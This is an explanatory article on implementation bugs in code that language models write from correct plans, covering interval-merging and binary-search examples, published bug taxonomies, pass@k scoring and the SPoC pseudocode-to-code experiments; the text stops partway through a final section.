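# Implementation bugs in code that language models write from correct plans

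## What it means for code to fail when its plan is right

A program written by a large language model can fail because the model solved a different problem from the one requested, or because it chose a method that does not work. It can also fail when the method is sound but the model makes a mistake turning it into code, such as leaving out a sort, using an index one place too far, or choosing a number type too small for the numbers it has to hold. This kind of mistake is an implementation bug. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large-scale optimisation problems, implementation errors were the largest category of failure for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

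Code is often written from a plan, which is any statement of how to solve the problem that comes before the code. A plan may be a numbered list of steps, or pseudocode, which has explicit loops and conditions but belongs to no programming language and cannot run. For contest problems it may be an editorial, a prose explanation of the solution, usually written by the problem's setter. A plan gives only the result of the reasoning that led to it, without the false starts and revisions. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces this distinction in its instructions to models, which ask for a short numbered plan covering data, control flow and important operations, and forbid code, alternative solutions and self-correction.

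A model produces the plan and the program by the same means. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probabilities for each new token depend on all the text before it. Wang and colleagues write the two steps as

$$p \sim M_P(p \mid x), \qquad c \sim M_C(c \mid x, p)$$

where x is the problem, p the plan and c the code. M_P is the planner and M_C the coder, which may be the same model. The plan enters the second step only as extra text for the coder to condition on. It makes some programs likelier and others less likely, and often that is enough, but nothing in the procedure checks the code against the plan. The words "sort by start" raise the probability of a call to a sorting function without making that call certain.

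*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests one way a model can leave a detail out of its code. It examined a model writing Python to sort pairs by their second element. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sort key, an internal feature was already promoting the "1" that the key would need several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model closed the bracket and left out the key. Because the researchers caused this omission deliberately, ordinary omissions may arise differently.

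### Three errors on one problem

In a misunderstanding error, the model solves a different problem from the one stated. In a plan error, the planned algorithm is wrong, incomplete or too slow. An implementation bug is a fault that appears in the program but not in the plan behind it.

Merging overlapping intervals, a common interview exercise, can go wrong in all of these ways. The input is a list such as [1,3], [2,6], [8,10], and the program must combine whatever overlaps, which here gives [1,6], [8,10]. The standard plan, which the interview-practice site NeetCode's *56. Merge Intervals* spells out in steps, comes down to "sort by start, then sweep". The sweep passes through the list once and compares each interval with the last merged one. If the new interval starts at or before the last end, the two overlap and the program keeps the larger end. Otherwise the new interval becomes a separate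 entry. The following Python program performs the sweep and omits the sort:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = [intervals[0]]
    for start, end in intervals[1:]:
        if start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The program merges [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] correctly because the intervals are already in order. The second interval starts at 2, before the first ends at 3, so the program extends the first to [1,6]. The third starts at 8, after 6, so it stays separate. If the same intervals are given in the order [8,10], [1,3], [2,6], the last end is 10 from the start. Because 1 is less than 10, the program treats [1,3] as an overlap and keeps the larger end, 10. It drops [2,6] for the same reason and returns only [8,10].

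The comparison with the last end is a valid test of overlap only if no later interval starts before the current one, which sorting guarantees. Three intervals can arrive in six orders, and this program handles only one of them correctly. The plan included the sort but the code left it out, so the fault is an implementation bug, and adding one line fixes it.

Suppose instead that the plan is to sort by start, sweep, and on each overlap take the end of the newer interval. Code that follows this plan returns [1,6], [8,10] for all six input orders, but on [1,10], [2,3] it returns [1,3], losing everything from 3 to 10. This is a plan error, and comparing the code with the plan would never expose it because the two agree. A plan can also be wrong because it is too slow. Comparing every interval with every other in a list of 200,000 means checking about 20 billion pairs, which is far too many for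 a one-second limit.

A model can make a misunderstanding error when merging intervals that only touch, such as [1,4] and [4,5]. NeetCode's interview exercise merges them into [1,5]. *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* (2024) uses the same sort and sweep on address ranges in machine code, where touching ranges do not count as overlapping, so it compares with "<" instead of "≤". A model that applies the machine-code rule to the interview exercise returns [1,4], [4,5], which is wrong even if the code matches its plan. If the plan had specified "≤", the same code would contain an implementation bug instead, so telling the two errors apart requires knowing the plan.

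Models sometimes substitute a more familiar problem for the one they were given. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes a task about detecting nested square brackets in a string. All six models in the study treated it as a check for whether brackets balance.

### Copilot and the overwritten obstacles

A reported implementation bug comes from Catir, Claesson and Tsoupidi (2025), in *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems*. They gave twelve university assignments to four tools, asked for solutions in Python, Java and C, and ran each program on 1,000 random tests. One assignment, the Cow Game, calls for a shortest path through a grid in which obstacles mark squares at given times. Copilot's C program had the right algorithm and passed 77.4% of the tests. Its fault lay in the code that reads the input:

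`grid[x-1][y] = t;`

This line stores the time t at which an obstacle marks a square. If two obstacles mark the same square at times 3 and 9, and the one at time 9 comes second in the input, the 9 overwrites the 3. The search itself is correct, but it runs on a grid that contains the wrong time. Storing the smaller value, `min(grid[x-1][y], t)`, fixes the bug.

Two of Copilot's other C programs from the same study are useful comparisons. One assignment was to pack items into as few boxes as possible, which needs an exact method. Copilot used a greedy shortcut, which is a plan error, and the program passed 75.4% of the tests. The other assignment was to bring several television channels to the same number without changing the same channel twice in a row. Copilot's program ignored that restriction and so solved an easier problem, yet it passed 96.4%. The share of tests passed is evidently a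 poor guide to what went wrong, since the program that solved the wrong problem scored highest.

A weakness of all such after-the-fact labels is that they depend on inferring the plan. Copilot wrote these programs with no written plan, so Catir and colleagues had to infer the intended algorithm from the finished code. This is easy for the Cow Game, because changing one expression fixes the program, but the inference is much less reliable for a program with several faults. An experimenter who supplies the plan does not have to infer it.

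### Pass@1 and hidden tests

Most studies of generated code use a harsher score than the share of tests passed. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, and pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with its first program:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{\text{problems whose first program passes every test}}{\text{all problems}}$$

Copilot's Cow Game program, right on 774 tests out of 1,000, would contribute nothing.

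Some studies draw many programs per problem to get a steadier estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark of hand-written problems, drew 200. They were estimating the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs is right. If c of n programs pass, the estimate for a problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

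The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all wrong. When k = 1, the fraction is (n − c)/n and the estimate reduces to c/n, so 50 passes out of 200 programs give an estimate of 0.25.

The tests that decide the score are normally hidden from the model, which gets only the problem statement and perhaps a sample input with its answer. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for instance, defines pass@1 over a hidden test suite. If the visible sample for the merging exercise is [1,3], [2,6], [8,10], the program without the sort passes it, and its score then depends on whether any hidden test has its intervals out of order.

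Test suites with too few tests overstate how often models write correct code. When Liu, Xia and colleagues gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. Even a thorough suite gives only a pass or a fail, so it can't show whether the model misread the problem, planned badly or coded badly.

### Binary search and the 32-bit integer

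People make these errors too, including people who know the algorithm well. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating on the other half. *Binary search algorithm* (Lin, 2019) reports that when Jon Bentley, who wrote the textbook *Programming Pearls*, assigned it as an exercise to professional programmers, ninety percent had not written a correct program after several hours. A 1988 study found accurate binary search code in only five of twenty textbooks.

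Even when the plan is right, a tiny slip can make the code fail. In *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer goes through a series of plausible versions of binary search that all fail. One of them moves the lower bound to the midpoint instead of one place past it, so it runs forever when it searches the list [0, 0] for the value 1.

Bentley's own program contained a bug that went unnoticed for two decades, although Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, an engineer at Google, reported it after the same fault turned up in Bloch's version for the Java library, where it had sat for about nine years. The line that finds the middle position was

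`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Bentley's plan for this step, to average the two bounds and round down, is correct. But a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, their sum is 3,100,000,000, which is too large even though each bound fits. The sum wraps around by 2³² to −1,194,967,296, and half of that is −597,483,648 instead of the true midpoint, 1,550,000,000. A list has no negative positions, so Java stops with an error. In C the behaviour is unpredictable.

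Bloch's repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`. The difference is 100,000,000, half of it is 50,000,000, and adding that to `low` gives 1,550,000,000, so every step stays within the permitted range. The bug appears only with lists of about a billion elements or more, which is why nobody encountered it in the 1980s. In Python, where whole numbers can grow as large as memory allows, the original expression is correct. So whether coding this plan in the obvious way produces a bug depends on the language.

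In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied 86,726 samples of generated code that contained compilation or runtime errors. They observe that such code often lacks input validation or memory-safety checks, which can lead to overflows.

### When the plan leaves something out

The definitions above depend on knowing what a plan contains, which is often not entirely clear. Even with the sort restored, the merging program crashes on an empty list because it starts by fetching the first interval, and there isn't one. The plan "Sort by start, then sweep" has no step for that case. If the problem allows empty lists, some readers will call the plan incomplete, while others will call the coder careless because sweeping through an empty list should clearly give an empty result.

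*DuET* (2026), a study that uses generated code and pseudocode to predict test outputs, contains a real example of this dispute, again over a missing sort. The task is to rearrange an array into the smallest possible order, moving values only among linked positions. The pseudocode puts the sorted values of each linked group back into the array, which "implicitly requires" sorting the group's positions first. The code used the positions in the order its search found them. If that order is 4, 1, 3 and the sorted values are 2, 5, 9, the smallest value lands in position 4 instead of position 1.

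*DuET* classifies this as an implementation error. There is decent evidence for that choice, because a language model that worked through the same pseudocode by hand inferred the ordering and predicted the correct output. But the plan did not state the ordering, and Sharifloo and colleagues classify incomplete sets of steps as flawed algorithm design.

Small slips can also be faults in either the plan or the code. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives an off-by-one bound as its example of a coding error, which a perfect debugger could fix without changing the algorithm. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) grades editorials written by models and counts an off-by-one slip, or a binary search whose midpoint update never converges, as a fault in the editorial. These classifications are compatible because a slip belongs to whichever text it first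 appears in.

When a plan leaves out a detail, a fair test is whether a program could follow every sentence of the plan and still give a wrong answer. If it could, the plan is incomplete. The program that omits the interval sort doesn't follow "sort by start", and Bloch's line doesn't compute the average that Bentley's description calls for, so both are implementation bugs. The *DuET* case is still arguable because it depends on how much one reads into a line of pseudocode. The test is also too strict to apply everywhere, since every useful plan leaves some details to the coder. A plan that specified every integer width, every index base and how to handle every empty input would be a program in another notation. Researchers have to decide how much detail to require, and if they require more, some of the same bugs count as plan errors instead of implementation bugs.

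## How bugs in generated code are classified

Much of what researchers know about mistakes in generated code comes from bug taxonomies, which are lists of error types with the number of times each occurred. To build one, researchers collect programs that failed, and several people read each program and label what is wrong with it. They usually create the labels as they read, a practice called open coding, and keep merging and splitting them until further failures require no new ones.

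Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe in unusual detail how they classified bugs in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*. They gave HumanEval's 164 tasks to six models: the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the smaller CodeGen, InCoder, SantaCoder and StarCoder. The models produced 557 wrong programs, including 19 that passed every test and whose errors were found only by reading them. Two of the researchers debugged 160 of the programs and drew up a first list of labels. Four researchers then independently labelled a batch of ten programs to check whether they agreed.

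They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. If labellers agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Kappa was only 0.37 for root causes in the first batch, because the list lacked some necessary labels. With more labels, it rose to 0.68 and then 0.84 in the next two batches, and it reached 0.91 for the two researchers who labelled the remaining programs. The labelling took about 328 hours of work.

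A high kappa means that people apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the labels capture where a fault came from. For example, two readers can agree that a program lacks a step without knowing why the step is missing.

### The 2024 taxonomies

Wang and colleagues identified 13 root causes, which they call semantic characteristics. One is an incorrect comparison. A HumanEval task asks whether a number is the sum of four positive even numbers, which is true of every even number from 8 upwards, but CodeGen wrote `n <= 8` instead of `n >= 8`. Another is a constant value error, as when SantaCoder removed vowels from a text using `'aeiou'`, which leaves capital vowels in place. A third is a missing step, as when InCoder counted the distinct characters in a string without first converting them to lower case. A fourth is wrong direction, where the program's overall logic departs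 from the task. Asked for the two numbers in a list that are closest to each other, InCoder wrote code that looks for the smallest and the largest. Wrong direction and incorrect conditions were the most common root causes across the six models.

In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) classified 5,072 bugs from seven models, the strongest of which were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short exercises with extra tests, and from APPS+, which adds harder interview and competition problems. They mainly divide the bugs by when the fault shows. A syntax bug stops Python from reading the program, a runtime bug crashes it, and a functional bug lets it finish with the wrong output. They divide these further into 12 narrower types, the largest of which, for almost every model on every benchmark,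 is "misunderstanding and logic error".

Twenty-two people with software engineering backgrounds did this labelling. When the researchers had GPT-4 label 100 of the programs alone, it chose the correct narrower type only 35.7% of the time, so it could not have replaced the human labellers.

The third study that year, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024), used more realistic tasks. CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, the model behind the original GitHub Copilot, rewrote functions from open-source projects. The researchers sampled 333 of the 1,997 failures and found ten patterns. The most common were misinterpretation of the prompt (20.8%) and missing corner cases (15.3%). Working independently, the two main labellers agreed on 78.2% of the bugs. About 38% of the programs needed more than one label.

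One of the ten patterns, which Tambon and colleagues call a non-prompted consideration, has no counterpart in the other two lists. In their example, Codex had to return a program's command-line flags in a space-separated string, and its last line was `return " ".join(sorted(flags))`. The function failed because it sorted the flags, which the prompt had not asked for. The interval-merging program had the opposite bug, since it omitted a necessary sort.

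### Weak and strong models

In the sample from Tambon and colleagues, the mix of errors changed with the strength of the model, though not neatly. Misinterpretations made up 22.8% of CodeGen's bugs and 15.0% of those from Codex, the strongest of the three models. Missing corner cases, where a program does the requested job but fails on an unusual input, rose from 5.6% for CodeGen to 23.5% for Codex. Syntax errors fell from 9.1% to 3.3%.

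On HumanEval, the four smaller models produced meaningless code in 7% to 25% of their failures, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never did. The smaller models also left out several steps at once more often, while the two large models' errors tended to involve wrong constants and wrong arithmetic. GPT-4's failures covered only nine of the 13 root causes, but it failed just 18 tasks, so each failure accounts for more than five percentage points in its results.

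Wang and colleagues also counted the character edits needed to turn each wrong program into a correct one. The median was higher for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than for the smaller models, and the two larger models' errors tended to span whole blocks of code. This suggests that strong models' failures are not just small slips in carrying out a correct plan.

The APPS+ results from Dou and colleagues show the same pattern. GPT-4 solved 51.5% of the problems, and Phi-3, a small open model, solved 8.0%. Misunderstanding and logic errors accounted for 31.3% of all problems with GPT-4 and 65.7% with Phi-3, but they made up similar shares of each model's failures, about 65% for GPT-4 and 71% for Phi-3.

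Dou and colleagues' counting method also hides some bugs in the weaker models' code. They record a functional bug only if the program runs to the end, so a program that crashes and also has faulty logic counts as a runtime bug. When they had GPT-4 repair its own failed programs, after one attempt 46% of those that had crashed ran to the end but gave wrong answers. The repair may have introduced some of those faults, but many were probably there all along. If a model's programs stop crashing, it will therefore seem to make more logical errors even if its logic hasn't changed.

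### Do low-level bugs disappear?

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o and concluded that low-level bugs decrease as models improve, while logical and semantic bugs become more prominent. A revised version covers 126 studies published up to June 2026. The conclusion fits the 2024 results, but Gao and colleagues warn that the evidence is weak, because researchers examined GPT-3.5 far more often than GPT-2 or GPT-4o and find more kinds of bug in models they study more. The survey's percentages also count studies instead of bugs. Functional bugs appear in 83% of the studies and syntax bugs in 48%, which reveals little about how often a model makes either. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations behind the models of late 2026.

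Models still make errors that stop a program from compiling. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) tested models on 212 real changes to eight open-source C projects, most of them 4 to 15 lines long. Between 2 and 32 of the generated changes failed to compile, depending on the model.

Even if low-level bugs become less common, implementation bugs may not. The survey's "semantic" category is broad. One of its examples is a Python function that calls `islower()` on dictionary keys and crashes when a key is an integer. Another category, logic bugs, includes both wrong algorithms and correct algorithms with a wrong condition. A model could stop making syntax errors and still leave out steps from good plans. *FrontierOR* found many implementation errors in recent models, which suggests that something like this happens.

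### What developers report

The most detailed taxonomy so far comes from everyday software work. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub records from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits (saved sets of changes) in which developers blamed an AI tool in the message, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They found 914 and kept 230 after removing false matches, duplicates and commits that were no longer accessible. They added 299 shared ChatGPT conversations that appeared to include an admission of error from the model, and interviews with 20 practitioners and researchers.

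The result is a list of 87 types of issue, which also covers matters such as documentation and readability. Functional faults are the largest group, at 38.8% of the cases. About a quarter are errors in building or compiling the code, most often calls to functions that don't exist, though the records go back to early 2022 and include many old models. The functional faults break down as follows:

| Functional fault | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
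|---|---|---|---|
| Data modelling, parsing and handling | 26 | 47 | 4 |
| Use of existing functions and libraries | 24 | 40 | 9 |
| Algorithm design | 7 | 54 | 10 |
| Control flow and logic | 27 | 30 | 8 |
| Missing or incomplete features | 10 | 29 | 10 |
| Robustness | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Computation | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Concurrency | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Two of these rows are close to the distinction between errors in the plan and errors in the code. Tufano and colleagues use "algorithm design" for a fundamentally unsuitable approach and "control flow and logic" for a plausible solution with a local error. Algorithm design accounts for 26% of the functional faults in the conversations but only 6% of those in the commits. They suggest that developers likely reject a program in conversation when its overall logic is visibly wrong, and so rarely commit it, but miss local errors. Counting only repository fixes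 would therefore badly underestimate plan errors.

The most frequent local error is a missing edge-case check, which appears 44 times across the three sources. Classic slips are much rarer, with five instances of wrong indexing and eight of wrong arithmetic. The method may miss some of these slips because it finds only bugs that someone noticed and attributed to an AI tool, and a fault like the integer overflow in Bloch's binary search can go unnoticed for years.

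The local and algorithmic categories are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. One developer complained that Copilot "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason", and Tufano and colleagues classified this as algorithm design. Codex's sorted flags are nearly the same mistake, but they have their own category in the 2024 study. Both are implementation bugs if a plan existed and did not mention sorting. Before discussing their disagreements, the labellers agreed on at least one detailed label for only 44% of the commits that both had labelled.

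Larger repository studies add little on this question. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified generated code from comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared it with older human code from the same projects. CodeQL, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of generated code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The lower rate is mildly encouraging about code quality, but the two most common kinds of alert concern unused or ineffective code, and such a scan can't detect that a list should have been sorted. Changes involving AI were slightly more likely to need a follow-up fix within 90 days, but the researchers detected fixes from words in commit messages, which don't show the kind of fault.

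### Which errors the code can reveal

None of these taxonomies sorts bugs by whether the plan already contained them. Their categories can still be regrouped that way, at least roughly:

| Likely origin | Categories |
|---|---|
| Nearly always an implementation bug | Syntax errors, missing imports, undefined names, calls to nonexistent functions, reversed comparisons, wrong starting values |
| Nearly always a plan error | Greedy shortcuts where the problem needs an exact method, algorithms that are too slow |
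| Unclear from the code | Missing steps, missing edge cases, wrong conditions, wrong constants, incomplete features, unrequested steps, wrong direction |

Errors in the top row mostly involve things that a plan in words doesn't contain, such as import statements and closing brackets. InCoder's program for converting a number to another base used `/` where it needed `//`, so Python kept the fractions. A plan that says "divide by the base and keep the whole part" can't contain that error. Wrong starting values are similar. One program in the study by Dou and colleagues uses a correct method to find the list with the largest sum, but it starts the best sum so far at 0. Given [-3] and [-1], it finds no sum above 0 and returns nothing. Very detailed pseudocode could contain the same mistake, which is why the table uses the words "nearly always".

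Fixing a bug in the middle row means replacing the method. Dou and colleagues cite a Fibonacci function that calls itself twice for each number. Computing the fiftieth Fibonacci number takes about 40 billion calls with this function and fewer than 50 passes through a simple loop. When a model writes the recursive version, the recursion was most likely part of its plan. But if a coding model receives a plan for the loop and writes the recursion anyway, that is an implementation bug, even though it looks like a poor choice of method.

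The bottom row holds the hard cases, and InCoder's missing step is a good test of them. The task was to count distinct characters regardless of case, and the program consisted of one line:

`return len(set(string))`

A function that should count distinct characters regardless of case returns 2 for "Aa" instead of 1. The model may have planned to convert the string to lower case and then left out the conversion, which would be an implementation bug. It may have planned only to collect and count the characters, which would be a plan error. Or it may have overlooked the words about case and solved a different problem. All three lead to the same line of code, and adding `.lower()` fixes it in every case, so neither the code nor the size of the repair shows which error occurred.

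Counting more programs doesn't help either. Suppose a planner leaves out a step in a share a of its plans, and the coder drops a step that the plan does contain in a share b of its programs. If the coder never restores a missing step, the share of programs without it is

$$a + (1-a)b = a + b - ab$$

This formula gives the same result if a and b are swapped. The step is absent from 9.91% of programs whether a is 1% and b is 9% or the other way around. The failed programs could be identical in both cases, even though about 90% of them contain an implementation bug in the first case and only about 9% in the second.

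Wrong constants and conditions raise the same problem. One HumanEval task asks for the number of sentences that start with the word "I". GPT-4's code checks only for the letter, so it also counts "It rained". Wang and colleagues label this a constant value error because adding a space to the constant fixes it, but GPT-4 may have misread the task. In a study by Dou and colleagues, a program has to join the numbers in a tuple, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. It multiplies the running total by ten and adds the next number, which works for single digits but turns (1, 23) into 33 instead of 123. The researchers say the model mistook joining for addition. It could equally have interpreted the task correctly but failed, in the plan or in the code, to account for two-digit numbers.

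Sometimes the text surrounding generated code shows how to classify a bug. In one conversation collected by Tufano and colleagues, a developer asked ChatGPT to add a method called Yield to an F# program, which it did correctly. When the developer then asked it to support more data types, the new version left out the Yield methods. A reader who saw only the final code would think the model never knew about the requirement, but the conversation shows that the model had already met it.

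The 2024 studies had no written plans to compare the code with, because they prompted the models to write code directly. This affects their largest categories most. Within misunderstanding and logic errors on APPS+, Dou and colleagues put 69.1% under a label that covers both models that misunderstood the whole problem and models that understood it but failed to build the right logic. That label can include misunderstandings, plan errors and implementation bugs, and nobody can separate them afterwards using only the programs.

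## Line-by-line pseudocode: the SPoC experiments

An experiment from before the large chat models started with written plans instead. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, collected 18,356 C++ programs that the contest site Codeforces had accepted as solutions to its easiest problems. They paid 59 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to describe the programs line by line, and then had a computer turn the descriptions back into code. These lines come from a program that sorts a list:

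| Pseudocode | C++ |
|---|---|
| let n be integer | `int n;` |
| read n | `cin >> n;` |
| set min_i to i | `int min_i = i;` |
| swap A[i], A[min_i] | `swap(A[i], A[min_i]);` |

Pseudocode this detailed settles the algorithm, so a wrong program contains an implementation bug unless the pseudocode itself has a mistake.

Earlier datasets were less suitable. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Source Code Comments* (2019) describes how Oda and colleagues trained statistical translation systems in 2015 in the opposite direction, from Python to pseudocode. *NAPS* (2018) paired contest programs with pseudocode and tests, but people wrote only 6% of the pseudocode. Templates produced most of the rest, using phrases that are nearly code, such as "increase var0 by 1".

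The SPoC programs average 14.7 lines and cover 677 problems. Kulal and colleagues set aside two groups of programs for testing. One covers 158 problems that don't appear in the training data, and the other has pseudocode by seven workers who wrote none of the training pseudocode. The system could try its programs on a few public tests, and the researchers also used hidden tests to judge whether the final program was correct.

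### How small errors compound

The translator was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network than those behind today's chat models, and it translated one line at a time. Kulal and colleagues checked each translated line by substituting it for the real line in the original program and running the tests. The translator's first choice passed for 84% to 87% of lines. But when they built whole programs from the first choices, only 17.8% worked on the unseen problems and 30.7% with the unseen workers.

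Some such drop is inevitable. If each of 14 lines is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that the whole program is right is

$$0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$$

To get 90% of such programs right, a translator would need to be right on 99.25% of lines.

If errors on each line were independent, a per-line accuracy of 84% to 87% would get every line of a 14.7-line program right only 8% to 13% of the time. The measured rates were higher, at 18.2% for unseen problems and 32.0% for unseen workers, partly because program lengths vary. At 85% per line, a 15-line program has a 9% chance of being entirely right, while a five-line program has 44% and a 25-line program 2%. An equal mix of five-line and 25-line programs also averages 15 lines, but 23% of them would be entirely right. Errors probably also cluster in programs with vague pseudocode.

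The lines also depend on one another through their variables. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (Zhong, Stern and Klein, 2020) gives the example "set N to 222222", which could become `int N = 222222;`, which creates the variable N, or `N = 222222;`, which changes an existing one. The first is an error if an earlier line in the same block has declared N, and the second is an error if no earlier line has. A translator that is given only one line doesn't have the information to choose between them.

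Lines that each work inside the original program can still clash when combined. Such clashes account for the drops from 18.2% to 17.8% on unseen problems and from 32.0% to 30.7% with unseen workers. The drops are small partly because the line-by-line check already catches many clashes, such as a second declaration of N.

### Search guided by compiler errors

Kulal and colleagues had the translator produce 100 candidates for each line, each with a probability, instead of relying on its first choice. For a 14-line program, that gives 10²⁸ combinations. Their search ranks the combinations by the product of their lines' probabilities and tries them from the highest down. Each trial compiles one program and, if it compiles, runs it on the public tests. The search stops when a program passes or the limit on trials is reached.

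Suppose a program has three lines with two candidates each. The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for the first line, 0.6 and 0.3 for the second, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the third. The more probable candidate is correct for the first two lines but wrong for the third. The search begins with all three first choices, which score 0.432. It then switches the second line (0.216), the first line (0.108) and both of them (0.054). These four programs all fail because they contain the same wrong third line. The fifth trial switches only that line (0.048) and finds the correct program.

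The compiler can help here, because compilation errors made up 88.7% of the failures during the search, and each comes with a message and a line number. But the line number is often misleading. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2020) gives an example in which line 5 declares `a` as a single character when it should be a string, and the compiler reports the error at line 9, where the program treats `a` as a string. Kulal and colleagues found that the reported line was wrong 21.7% of the time, and that simply demoting that line's candidate made the search worse.

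They therefore trained a classifier to pick out the faulty line from the pseudocode, the code and the error message. When the classifier is at least 95% confident, the search multiplies the probability of that line's current candidate by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.1, the probability of the bad candidate in the three-line example falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and the correct program comes second instead of fifth.

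The SPoC experiments also tested prefix-based pruning, which replaces the classifier's guess with extra compilations. The method cuts the program off at or just before the reported line, adds closing braces and compiles what remains. If this prefix fails to compile, almost no continuation can make it compile, so the search excludes every program that begins the same way. Each extra compilation uses up a trial. The method did better than the classifier only with budgets above about 1,500 trials.

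One program had to check whether an input was the word "half". The pseudocode was "if s is half", and the translator scored `s / 2 == 0` and `s % 2 == 0` well above other translations. Neither compiles, because s is a string. The plain search took 1,511 trials to find a correct program, and prefix-based pruning took 413.

The classifier could also make the search worse. In another program, the pseudocode "create int l, p and q" became `int a, p, q;`, and the compiler reported an undeclared `l` at the next line, which reads the three values. The classifier identified that line as the faulty one, although it had no error, and the search never solved the problem. The plain search solved it in 80 trials.

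Overall, the success rate rose from 24.6% with first choices to 44.7% within 100 trials. (The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 25.6%, but the 24.6% in its introduction fits the results on the two test sets.) Most of the gain came from trying more programs. In Yasunaga and Liang's comparison, the best use of compiler errors at 100 trials added only 1.7 percentage points to plain search on unseen problems, and 2.7 with unseen workers.

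Yasunaga and Liang's own system, DrRepair, rewrites the faulty line instead of choosing another candidate. They found that 31% of SPoC's compilation errors were undeclared names and 18% were conflicting types or declarations, so about half concerned how one line fits with others. DrRepair fixed 56.2% of single errors from the code and the compiler message alone, and 68.0% when it also had the pseudocode. The pseudocode probably helps because there are often several ways to make a program compile, and only some of them follow the plan.

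### Semantic scaffolds

Zhong and colleagues ruled out many bad combinations of candidate lines before compiling anything. For each line, their system records which control structures and blocks it opens or closes, and which variables it declares or uses. A semantic scaffold is the sequence of these records for a whole program. A valid scaffold has matching braces and indentation, never uses a variable before its declaration, and never declares one twice in the same block.

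The system first searches for likely valid scaffolds, extending them line by line and keeping the 50 most probable at each step. It then fills the best 20 with code. Within a scaffold, it can again choose each line separately, because any candidate with the right record will fit. In the "set N" example, the scaffold specifies whether N already exists, which determines the translation to use. The rules also help when pseudocode omits quotation marks. The system can translate "If lucky is A" as `if (lucky == A)`, with A as a variable, but it rejects this translation if no line has declared A.

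With unseen workers, the system's first program was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for first choices in the original study. The rules for braces and control structures alone gave 42.8%, so the variable rules added only about three points. Within 100 trials, the system solved 55.1% of all test programs. On unseen problems, its first 11 programs did as well as the first 3,000 from the earlier search.

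| Method | Trials | Unseen problems | Unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice for every line | 1 | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| Plain search | 100 | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Search guided by compiler errors | 100 | 34.2% | 53.7% |
| DrRepair | 100 | 38.5% | 57.0% |
| Semantic scaffolds | 100 | 46.1% | 62.8% |

Zhong and colleagues had a slightly better translator but a harder task, so the comparison isn't exact. The original study had supplied the correct code for the roughly 26% of lines that have no pseudocode, such as lone braces, whereas Zhong and colleagues did not. In 2023, *Knowledge Transfer for Pseudo-code Generation from Low Resource Programming Language* reported 53.2% and 67.1% at 100 trials.

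In 32% of programs, at least one line had no correct translation among its 100 candidates, so no search over those candidates could succeed. Zhong and colleagues examined 200 of these lines by hand. They attributed 47.5% of the failures to the translator, which had failed on clear pseudocode, and 13% to ambiguous pseudocode. The pseudocode misspelled a variable in another 15% and was otherwise wrong in 23.5%, so 38.5% of the failures were plan errors.

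Their example of a translator error suggests that the true share of plan errors is higher still. The pseudocode specifies five integers "with val = 0", and the translator wrote `int value1, value2, val = 0, a, b;`, as instructed. The original program has `int value1, value2, val, a, b = 0;`, which in C++ sets only `b` to zero. The worker who wrote the pseudocode had misread the code, so this is a plan error too.

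### Programs that compile and are wrong

Compiler feedback and scaffolds can only detect code that breaks the rules of the language. `a += 1` and `a -= 1` have the same record in a scaffold, and both compile. A C++ version of the interval-merging program would compile with or without its sort. Zhong and colleagues give a subtler example, in which the last line inside the loop is wrong:

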